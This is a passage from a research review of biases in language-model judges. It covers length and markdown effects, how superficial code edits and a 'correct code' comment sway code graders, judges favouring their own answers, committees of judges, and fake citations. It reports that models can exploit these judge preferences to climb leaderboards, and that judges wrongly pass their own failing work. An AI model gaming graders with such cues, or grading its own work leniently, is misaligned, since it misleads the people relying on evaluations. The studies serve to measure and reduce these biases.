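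Hu and colleagues propose comparing answers of similar length instead. They had GPT-4 write baseline answers in five length bands, from under 200 words to between 800 and 1,000, and compared each model's answer with the baseline in the same band. Under the same three prompts, the judge's win rates were within about 1.1 points of the human ones. This method avoids estimating what would happen at equal length, but a baseline answer that has to reach 800 words may contain padding, which would make it easier to beat.

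They also used these baselines to check how much of the gain from preference training is due to length. Training the 70-billion-parameter version of TÜLU 2, an open model, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers lengthened its answers from 184 to 267 words on average. Its win rate rose by 8.3 points against the ordinary baseline and by 7.0 points against baselines of matching length, so most of the gain remained after controlling for length. The smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, gained 4.7 points against the ordinary baseline and 3.2 against those of matching length.

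The regression can also reward answers for being short when they are short because they are bad. Dubois and colleagues tested this by cutting nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, sparing only those that did much better than the rest and were about as long as the baseline's. The correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%, because the bad answers were also the short ones and the regression attributed their losses to length. Adding a penalty that keeps φ small lowered this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate. The penalty had almost no effect on models whose answers weren't manipulated to exploit the correction.

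Benchmarks that use direct scoring have the same problem. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares the length of each answer to an open-ended question with the median, which is 1,151 characters for its standardised cases. It lowers the scores of longer answers and raises those of shorter ones. Any answer with a safety-critical error stays at zero, so a dangerous answer can't gain points by being short, though an incomplete one still can.

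Dubois and colleagues note that the regression could include terms for other cues, such as the presence of lists. Each new term would carry the same risk, since a list can also make an answer easier to use.

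## Headings, lists and bold text

Chat models usually format their answers in markdown, which marks layout with ordinary characters. A hash sign starts a heading, a hyphen starts a list item, and double asterisks surround bold text. Chat applications display these marks as formatting, while a judge normally reads the marks themselves. Experimenters can therefore change an answer's formatting while keeping its content nearly the same, which is harder to do when they change its length.

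### The same content in markdown and in prose

Soumik's dataset has 50 questions for this test, ten each on maths, coding, facts, following instructions and creative writing. For every question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same content once in markdown and once in plain prose, so the right verdict is always a tie. The judges could declare a tie, and their prompt was minimal and didn't mention formatting.

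The first version of the paper gave signed bias scores of 0.76 to 0.92 for the five judges and called style the dominant bias, but the markdown answer came first in every pair. The scores below come from the revised version, which averages results from the original 50 pairs and copies with the answers in reverse order.

| Judge | All topics | Maths | Coding | Facts | Instructions | Creative writing |
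|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +1.00 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.15 | +0.40 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

Three judges still strongly favour markdown, but GPT-4o's preference nearly disappears, averaging 0.10 across the original and mirrored pairs. If GPT-4o still scored at least 0.76 on the original pairs, it must have scored −0.56 or lower on the mirrored ones (2 × 0.10 − 0.76), so it mostly picked whichever answer came first. Mirroring may not explain the whole drop. GPT-4o's ties on the 400 MT-Bench comparisons also fell from 34 to 14 between the two versions of the paper, so its verdicts had also changed for some other reason. Soumik used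 a general model name that can refer to different releases over time.

Each topic score comes from only 20 comparisons, so GPT-4o's −0.15 on coding is a net difference of three verdicts. The larger differences are stronger evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the markdown version in all 20 maths comparisons and all 20 factual ones, whichever version came first, but had no net preference in creative writing.

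The study has one author and uses few questions. A single model wrote all the pairs and was also one of the judges, and the five judges date from 2024 and 2025. The scores are also only slightly relevant to the Arena-Hard results, where a model that wrote heavily formatted answers came first on style. GPT-4o is the only judge that both studies used, and it had the weakest preference for markdown here, so headings and lists alone don't explain very well the high marks it gave for style in Arena-Hard.

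*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) has judges compare an answer with the same answer after a single markdown bullet is added in front. The two answers always appear in the same order, so the score has the same flaw as Soumik's first version. The score also depends on the length of the answer, perhaps because a bullet changes a two-word answer more than it changes a paragraph. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4 and top-ranked preference models strongly prefer lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that language models can exploit these preferences to climb the AlpacaEval ranking.

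### When the formatted answer is wrong

If two answers are equally good and a judge picks the formatted one, it may only be using formatting to break the tie. Testing whether formatting can outweigh substance requires a formatted answer that is worse in some other way.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* includes such a test, with 500 school-level maths problems that each come with a correct and an incorrect solution. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the incorrect one like a textbook, with a header for each step, typeset equations and a boxed result, and reduced the correct one to plain text. In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. The plain solution finds 290 pears and 490 pieces of fruit in total. The formatted one mistakes the 90 extra pears for the total number of pears and gives a boxed answer of 290 pieces of fruit.

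Formatting rarely led the judges to pick the wrong solution. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct one in 97.6% of pairs, gpt-oss-120b in 95.2% and Gemma 4 26B in 91.2%. The errors, 12 to 44 pairs per judge, may not be due to formatting, because the paper doesn't give the judges' accuracy on the same solutions without the rewriting. A judge that can't find the mistake might have picked the wrong solution anyway.

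Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, designed their benchmark to separate these explanations. They start with pairs of answers that people have already compared, add a cue such as attractive formatting, and use a strong model to filter out pairs in which the change reversed which answer is better. Their bias measure counts only pairs that the judge got right before the change, so a judge's failure to understand the maths doesn't count as bias.

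The maths test also made it easy for judges to resist formatting. The prompt told them to prioritise correctness and avoid bias, and each pair had one objectively correct answer. Soumik's test compared answers with no difference in substance. Many real comparisons lie between these two cases. For example, one egg recipe might have a clear numbered list, while the other, in a single paragraph, adds that older eggs are easier to peel. Neither experiment shows how much better the content must be to outweigh the list.

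### Presentation in code grading

It is easier to check that a change of presentation leaves the substance alone in code, because renaming variables doesn't change what a program does. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected 200 beginner-level programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect program submitted by people for each problem. They removed all comments, made superficial changes to the programs, and asked judges whether each program was correct, without giving them test cases or a reference solution.

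One change added the comment "correct code" at the top, another replaced every variable name with 24 random letters, and a third added a function that the program never uses. The table shows the share of incorrect Python programs that each judge accepted as correct.

| Judge | Unchanged | "Correct code" comment | Random names | Unused function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 49.0% | 44.6% | 32.8% |
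| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 48.2% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 34.7% | 31.0% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 41.9% | 18.1% | 17.2% |

The "correct code" comment had the largest effect, and it also made judges accept more of the programs that were correct. Llama 3.1 70B went from accepting 49.0% of correct programs to accepting 83.3%. Because it had been too strict before, its overall accuracy rose from 66% to 71%. Anyone who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the comment had improved the judge, although the comment contains no information about the program.

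The effect of random names is more surprising, since they make code harder for people to read. Moon and colleagues varied the length of the names, using Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. Single-letter names made the judge slightly stricter, but names of two or more letters made it accept more programs of both kinds, and the effect grew with length. The researchers suggest that judges may treat longer names as a sign of sophistication. A simpler possibility is that a judge that can't follow the code finds fewer faults, real or imagined, and passes a program when it finds none.

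Adding one unused function to a program had no consistent effect across judges. With eight unused functions, the share of incorrect programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted rose from 36.5% to 53.4%. These programs were more than five times their original length, so the increase may reflect a length bias rather than a response to apparent complexity.

Misleading comments can also lead a judge to reject a correct program. GPT-4o accepted 84.7% of correct Python programs, but only 60.5% when a few comments described a different task from the one the code performed. The judges had to decide only whether the program worked, although a code-review guideline could reasonably penalise misleading comments. The section "Citations, expert labels and other signs of authority" covers comments about the programmer's experience.

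Moon and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases and assess the programs against them. For incorrect programs, this reduced the average shift caused by the superficial changes from 8.4 to 4.1 points, but it also lowered the judge's accuracy on unchanged programs from 71.6% to 66.8%. All the judges in this study date from early 2025 or before, and newer models may read code well enough that a comment affects their judgments less.

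### Style control on Arena-Hard

Benchmarks compare whatever answers the models produce, so they can't use controlled pairs. They can instead use style control, which extends AlpacaEval's length correction to formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it for Chatbot Arena's human votes. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the leaderboard has used it by default since May 2025. Li and colleagues applied the same method to the Arena-Hard judge's verdicts.

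The regression has four style features: the length of the answer, and the number of headings, list items and bold passages relative to that length. For answers A and B, the probability that the judge prefers A is

P = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each θ is a model's strength, as in the ordinary ranking. Each z is the difference between the answers on one feature, and its γ measures how strongly that feature affects the verdict. The leaderboard uses only the θ values, which estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

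Before a final rescaling, z = (a − b)/(a + b), where a and b are the two answers' values for the feature. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative to the size of the values. A gap of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) gives a length difference of 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20. When only one answer has headings, its z is 1 whether it has one heading or ten.

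To test the correction, Li and colleagues told three models to use as much markdown as possible or none at all. Each cell shows the Arena-Hard scores before and after style control, in that order.

| Model | No style instruction | As much markdown as possible | No markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.6 → 75.5 | 74.5 → 69.3 | 61.7 → 62.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.5 → 41.7 | 44.9 → 34.9 | 37.5 → 39.9 |
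| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23.1 → 33.2 | 22.0 → 27.9 | 18.0 → 30.4 |

Even before the correction, extra markdown raised Llama's score by only 0.4 points and slightly lowered the other two models' scores. Doing without markdown lowered scores by 5 to 17 points, though those answers were also 14% to 21% shorter. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, seems to have given lower scores to answers without the usual formatting but no higher scores for extra formatting.

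With style control, the no-markdown version of Llama scores within 1.8 points of the ordinary version, and a version told to give as much detail as possible falls from first place to third. Li and colleagues conclude that developers can't raise a style-controlled score by manipulating length or markdown. Their results support this for the instructions they tried, since none of the altered versions beats the ordinary one with style control.

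The correction may go too far for Llama, whose heavily formatted version lost 10 points although the extra markdown had gained it almost nothing. The regression applies the same coefficients to every model and assumes that each step up in formatting has the same effect, so it can subtract points that the judge never added for formatting. Alternatively, the instruction may have made the content worse and the formatting compensated for this, in which case the lower score is fair. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the correction if anything removes too little, because the no-markdown version still trails by 13 points.

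Style control also raised the rank correlation between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena's ranking for difficult English prompts from 0.949 to 0.986. The human ranking in this comparison had received the same correction, so the two rankings would still agree if the regression wrongly removed credit for useful lists from both.

### Formatting as part of clarity

Soumik concedes that some of the preference for markdown may reflect a real gain in readability. All five judges favour markdown less in creative writing than in factual answers, which fits this explanation because stories rarely need headings. In a textbook chapter published by Manning, the author goes further and argues that style is intertwined with the information itself. On this view, training on human preferences would still be worth something to users even if it only made models more fun to use.

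The signed bias score can't show whether a preference for formatting is a bias, because it measures how often a judge prefers the formatted answer, not by how much. Suppose a numbered list makes an egg recipe slightly easier to follow, and the guideline includes clarity. If the recipes are otherwise equal, a perfect judge would pick the list every time and score +1.00, as Claude Sonnet 4 did on maths. Human choices on the same pairs give a better baseline (see "The same cues shown to human raters").

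A guideline could settle much of this in advance. It would have to specify where people will read the answer, since markdown helps in a chat window but leaves stray asterisks in a plain-text email and is useless in speech. It would also have to define when structure helps and how much weight to give it relative to everything else. For the egg recipe, it might require numbered steps when the order matters, give no credit for headings or bold text, and consider layout only when recipes tie on method and time. A judge that preferred a recipe for its bold heading would then clearly be breaking the guideline.

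Writing the rule down doesn't guarantee that the judge will follow it. Judges given the Arena-Hard prompt, which told them to mark down overlong lists, still ranked first a model whose answers were full of them. Soumik's alternative is to give all answers the same formatting before the judge sees them. This works well if the guideline excludes formatting. If clarity is a criterion, however, it removes some of what the judge is supposed to grade. For example, a table of cooking times for different egg sizes would be much less useful as a paragraph.

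## Judges grading their own answers against pass-or-fail criteria

Giving every answer the same formatting removes headings and bold text but leaves the wording, and a judge may favour wording that resembles its own. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested for this by comparing each model's win rate under a judge with its win rate among human voters. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. But the judges also favoured some other models, and the data were limited, so they could not determine whether judges prefer their own answers.

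### Recognition or familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model was then given pairs of summaries and picked the better one and, in a separate prompt, the one it had written. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of people and the other two models with 73.5% accuracy. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so with over 90% accuracy. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with a source. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured whichever summary carried their own name, even when the label was false.

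The study did not control for which summaries were better, but Panickssery and colleagues offer indirect evidence of bias. For example, if GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own 60% of the time on the same pairs, the shares add up to 130%. They would add up to 100% if the two judges agreed about quality, so at least one judge must be favouring its own summaries more than their quality justifies, though the sum doesn't show which.

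In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) compared the verdicts of eight language-model judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of cases when they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% when they preferred the other one. The difference gave GPT-4 a bias score of 0.52, the highest of the eight. Three judges had negative scores, which means they underrated their own answers. GPT-4's score may be too high, because people preferred the other answer in only 278 of the 2,238 pairs. Some of those 278 votes may have been careless or unusual, and even a judge that ignored authorship would often disagree with such votes.

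Wataoka and colleagues explain judges' preference for their own answers by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity for that model. Four of the six open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and it made little difference whether the judge had written them. On this account, a judge favours familiar wording, and its own is the most familiar. The researchers could not obtain perplexity values for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that rewriting answers in one common style reduces self-preference. This fits both the familiarity explanation and the explanation that judges recognise their own answers, since rewriting makes a text less familiar and harder to recognise.

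### When a model is right to prefer itself

A strong model often writes the better answer, so it should often pick its own. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated deserved from undeserved self-preference by using maths, factual and coding questions with known answers and looking at pairs in which only one answer was correct. On maths, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

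Both figures can be true because the model is seldom wrong. Suppose it is right in 96 of 100 such pairs and picks its own answer in all 96. If it also picks its own answer in 3 of the 4 pairs where it is wrong, 96 of its 99 votes for itself (97%) are still correct.

A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to grade answers to it, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) therefore replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and counts only the extra votes that the judge gives its own wrong answer as self-preference.

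| Judge and task | Chance of picking its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer, points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

The control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference across 37,448 comparisons that reproduce four earlier studies, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The last row reproduces the summarisation test by Panickssery and colleagues. In that test, GPT-4 picked other models' inferior summaries more often than its own, although GPT-5, rather than people, labelled which summaries were inferior.

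### Criteria that a program can check

In all of these experiments, the judge compared two answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether self-preference persists when the judge sees one answer and one pass-or-fail criterion at a time. They chose two benchmarks on which a program can check every criterion, so that no criterion is open to interpretation. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". They also took 177 problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and treated each of the problems' 5,685 tests as a criterion. Twelve models answered the questions and then judged all the answers.

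For a judge J and a model G that wrote the answers, the false-pass rate is

F(J, G) = failed criteria that J marks as passed / all criteria that G's answers fail

The self-preference ratio compares the judge's false-pass rate on its own answers with its average rate on those of unrelated models:

ratio = F(J, J) / average of F(J, G) over unrelated models G

The average leaves out models from the judge's own family. If a judge wrongly passes 10% of its own egg recipes that omit the cooking time, and 5% of such recipes by unrelated models, its ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, even if the judge is lenient towards all models.

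The table also includes HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose criteria no program can check. An asterisk marks ratios whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54* | 1.16* |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.03* |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08* | 1.03 | 1.10* |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | 1.17* | 0.80* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34* | 0.71* |
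| Qwen3 4B | 1.06 | 2.21* | 0.96* |
| Qwen3 30B | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.06* |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30* | 0.83 | 1.12* |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.30 | 5.97* | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15* | 1.54* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71* | 0.90* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78* | 0.93 |

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios are above 1, but only two are clearly above it. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on 32 failed criteria, seven of which it wrongly passed, and has an interval of 0.48 to 2.53. On LiveCodeBench, eight judges clearly favour their own answers.

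These verdicts violate the guideline, since a program either passes a test or doesn't. Clear criteria are therefore not enough to prevent self-preference. In the exam study described earlier, where the guideline contained the official answer, judges showed no preference for answers from their own model family. A LiveCodeBench test helps the judge less than an official answer does, because the judge still has to work out what the program does.

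### What a ratio of 20 means

GPT-5 reached the right verdict on 97% of the LiveCodeBench tests, the highest accuracy of the twelve judges. Its own programs failed 337 tests, and it wrongly passed 128 of them. That false-pass rate of 38.0% was about 20 times its average of 1.88% for unrelated models.

The ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 makes so few mistakes with other models' code. The 128 false passes are 0.2% of the roughly 68,000 verdicts it gave, so they hardly affect its accuracy. But they alone would raise the pass rate of GPT-5's own programs from 94.1% to 96.3%.

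A judge that makes many mistakes can't reach such a ratio. Llama 4 Scout wrongly passes 67.8% of unrelated models' failed tests, so even if it passed every one of its own failures, its ratio would be only 1.47. The ratio is therefore a poor way to rank judges, as the false-pass rates show:

| Judge | Own failed tests passed | Unrelated models' | Ratio | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 36.1 |
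| gpt-oss-120b | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 16.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 13.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 19.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 | 11.4 |

Maverick's ratio is less than a quarter of gpt-oss-120b's, yet its gap in percentage points is larger. GPT-5 comes first on both measures.

The published interval for GPT-5's ratio, 16.6 to 24.6, is probably too narrow. Pombal and colleagues calculated it by resampling individual tests as if they were independent. But each problem has about 32 tests, and a judge that mistakes a broken program for a working one will probably mark many of that program's tests as passed.

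### Whether strong models' mistakes are harder to spot

GPT-5's mistakes may also be subtler than those of weaker models, which would raise its ratio even without self-preference. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping the programs according to how accurately all twelve judges graded them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in four of the groups. It was zero among the programs that were easiest to judge, where GPT-5 had failed about 70 tests and, as a judge, wrongly passed none of them.

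They also limited the comparison to tests that GPT-5 and one other model had both failed. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own programs 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 12.3 times as often as Qwen3 235B's. These results still show self-preference, but they suggest that the figure of 20 overstates it. The judge gpt-oss-120b had a ratio of 5.97 for its own programs but 8.95 for those of GPT-5, the other OpenAI model in the study. If favouring its own text were the whole explanation, it should have been most lenient with its own programs.

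Another possibility is that a model repeats its own misunderstanding. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when writing the program, it may misread it the same way when judging, and the program will then look correct. That would produce a high ratio even if GPT-5 were just as lenient towards another model's program with the same mistake. For the older models in their study, Roytburg and colleagues did compare the judge's wrong answers with identical wrong answers from other models. As in their main findings, most of the self-preference disappeared but some remained.

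Pombal and colleagues also tested recognition and familiarity on the nine judges with open weights. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for programs that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. This supports the recognition account, although a judge might also be more likely to identify a program as its own if the program looks correct to it. Familiarity explains less, because the ratio was still 1.48 among the quarter of programs with the lowest perplexity, and it should have been close to 1 if low perplexity were the whole cause. Across all twelve judges, the ratio also rose with program length, from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of each judge's programs to 5.32 for the longest, perhaps because longer programs are harder to check.

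### Other grading formats and more reasoning

Pombal and colleagues also compared grading formats using the IFEval criteria. Self-preference was about the same in direct scoring as in pass-or-fail grading, but considerably worse in pairwise comparison. They suggest that a judge can more easily identify and favour its own answer when it sees another answer beside it. Showing all the criteria at once led to slightly less self-preference than showing them one at a time. They left GPT-5 and the two Claude models out of this comparison to save money, so it doesn't cover the judge with the highest ratio.

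More reasoning did not clearly lower the ratio on IFEval. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 with low reasoning effort and 1.60 with high effort, both with wide intervals. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio rose from 0.98 in the default setting to 1.63 with high effort, while accuracy rose from 84% to 92%.

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, had found that judges that reasoned before their verdict picked their own wrong answers less often. The two findings may be compatible because they rest on different measures. In its default setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed 36% of its own failed criteria and 37% of unrelated models'. If reasoning cut these rates to 16% and 10%, the judge would make fewer than half as many mistakes in its own favour, but the ratio between the rates would rise from about 1 to 1.6. When Roytburg and colleagues added their control to the same kind of test, reasoning helped some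 judges, but self-preference increased in the Qwen models.

### Committees of judges

If each judge favours itself, combining judges from different families should reduce the bias. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed a committee of three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, which vote or average their scores. On questions that require several searches, the paper compared the accuracy that each judge assigned to various models with the accuracy that human annotators assigned. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the committee and 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. On one dataset, every judge that was also being evaluated scored its own answers more generously than any other judge scored them. The committee also cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4 Turbo.

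Pombal and colleagues formed a committee from the largest model of each of their five families and took the majority verdict. On LiveCodeBench, the ratios changed as follows:

| Whose programs | That model as the only judge | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

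The reduction is significant for every model except Qwen3 235B. On IFEval, the committee made no significant difference for any of the five.

GPT-5's remaining 4.18 can't come from self-preference alone. A majority needs three votes and GPT-5 has only one, so at least two models from other families must also have marked each of those failed tests as passed. The committee's ratios roughly follow the five models' coding ability, as you would expect if models that code better make mistakes that are harder to spot.

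Judges also share errors that voting can't remove. On the criteria that all twelve models failed, the right verdict is always "fail", so any agreement beyond chance must come from judges making the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues measured this agreement at 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Adding judges helps little when their errors overlap, so the choice of judges can matter more than their number. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026), 32 models decided how pairs of sentences relate logically. By a measure of how their errors coincided, the 32 judges were worth only about two independent votes. In committees of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate members with weaker but less similar models made the errors more varied and slightly raised accuracy.

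The evidence is less clear on which committee members best reduce self-preference. Pombal and colleagues conclude that including accurate judges matters most, but they base this on a regression that predicts the members' average ratio when each judges alone, not the committee's ratio. In that regression, higher accuracy goes with a higher ratio, so it can't show that accurate members reduce the bias.

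### Medical answers without a checkable truth

HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote the criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Some criteria are negative, so an answer loses points for meeting them, for example by being too wordy.

To measure the effect on scores, Pombal and colleagues took the difference between each judge's score for a model and a reference score, then subtracted the judge's average difference across all models to remove general leniency. By this measure, Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points out of 100, and GPT-5 by 4.6. Leading models' scores can differ by less than that. Six of the twelve judges raised their own scores, four lowered them by up to 2.1 points, and two showed no clear effect.

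Some of the 10.9 points may not be self-preference, since six other judges also overrated Gemma 3 4B by 3 to 5 points. The scores and ratios don't always agree. Llama 4 Scout has a ratio of 0.80, which suggests that it grades its own answers harshly, yet it raised its own score by 2.6 points. The ratio counts only the criteria that the judge wrongly passes, while the score also depends on the criteria it wrongly fails and on how many points each criterion is worth.

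A ratio below 1 can also depend on which models the judge is compared with. Claude Haiku 4.5's ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13 when the comparison included only models with similar HealthBench scores. The two Llama 4 models' ratios stayed well below 1, at 0.71 and 0.82, so their reversed preference is more robust.

Pombal and colleagues then used a regression to find which criteria increase self-preference. Negative criteria, which require the judge to find a fault in its own text, raised the extra odds that a judge wrongly favours its own answer by 8%, a small but consistent effect. Among types of conversation, the extra odds roughly doubled for emergency referrals and global health, and rose 6.5-fold for communication, although the last estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 1.1 to 38.

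They conclude that subjective topics are especially exposed, but the evidence is mixed. The regression also sorts criteria by the quality they test, and criteria on communication quality were no more exposed than those on accuracy. The same was true of criteria on following instructions, which are usually easier to verify. The type of conversation seems to matter, but the results don't show that subjectivity is the reason.

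All the HealthBench results depend on the reference, which is the majority verdict of five judges: Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 235B, gpt-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every judge's family is represented among these five, so a bias shared within a family can affect the reference and go unmeasured. Rebuilding the reference without the judge's own family raised GPT-5's ratio from 1.54 to 1.67 and gpt-oss-120b's from 1.00 to 1.26. Most other judges' ratios changed little. Pombal and colleagues therefore regard their original figures as conservative.

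Errors in the reference can also exaggerate self-preference. If GPT-5 correctly passes one of its own answers and the committee wrongly fails it, the measurement counts this as self-preference. GPT-5 wrote the highest-scoring answers on HealthBench, and nine of the other eleven judges underrated it compared with the reference, so weaker judges may well miss some of its merits. Agreement with physicians is a partial check. On HealthBench's own test of judges, GPT-5 scored 0.64 out of a perfect 1, and the four committee members with published results scored between 0.61 and 0.68. GPT-5 matched physicians no better than they did, which makes it less likely that it was right where the committee was wrong. With scores this low, however, the committee is only a rough substitute for physicians.

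## Citations, expert labels and other signs of authority

A judge can favor an answer labeled as its own, as Panickssery and colleagues found, and other claims about where an answer comes from can sway it too. Some of these signals, such as a citation or a scholarly tone, are part of the answer, while others, such as "written by an expert", are labels attached to it. Adding to an egg recipe that a named cookbook recommends ten minutes changes the answer and, if the book exists, gives the reader something to check. Adding a line below the recipe that credits a professional chef leaves the recipe unchanged. Comparing an answer with and without a label is therefore a cleaner test of bias than comparing it with and without a citation.

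### Fake citations inside the answer

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced CALM, a set of automated tests for 12 biases. To test for authority bias, they used 150 pairs of answers and had GPT-4 Turbo invent a book reference, a quotation from a famous person or a web address as a source. Six judges had to pick a winner from each pair, with and without the fake source. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stayed the same. Because the judges' settings allowed some randomness, the researchers also repeated comparisons without changing anything.

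| Judge | Same verdict, nothing changed | Fake book | Fake quotation | Fake web address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90.6% | 62.8% | 66.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 80.0% | 74.7% | 81.3% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 76.5% | 75.8% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 78.5% | 74.5% | 80.5% |

Web addresses changed the fewest verdicts for every judge, perhaps because they are short and familiar. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its verdict far more often with a fake book than on a plain repeat, but GPT-4 Turbo changed its verdict about as often with a fake source as without one. The comparison is approximate because the first column covers the whole dataset of 439 pairs.

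The robustness rate falls whether a judge switches to the answer with the fake source or away from it, so the table shows that fake sources change verdicts but not that judges favor answers that cite them.

The paper's worked example does show a switch towards the fake source. The question was whether extreme poverty has increased, and GPT-3.5 Turbo first preferred an answer that explained why people misjudge the trend. It switched to the other answer once that answer included an invented web address. Ye and colleagues call authority an explicit bias, meaning that the judge states its preference for citations. But here the judge never mentions the web address in its explanation. It praises the answer for being direct and for its World Bank statistics, which were there before the change. The reversal could also be chance, since GPT-3.5 Turbo changed about 9% of its verdicts when nothing was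 different.

In direct scoring, citations seem to raise scores very little. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added favourable and unfavourable cues to answers from nine benchmarks and had judges score them from 1 to 10. They give a full breakdown for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Inserting a plausible academic citation changed this judge's average score by only about 0.02 points, with the largest gain, 0.21, on medical research questions. Unfavourable authority cues lowered the score by 0.79. Putting "GPT-4:" in front of an answer similarly made almost no difference, while "GPT-2:" lowered its score by 0.38 points. The main exception among the favourable cues was a sentence claiming, without evidence, that the answer had been carefully revised, which raised the score by nearly 0.8 points.

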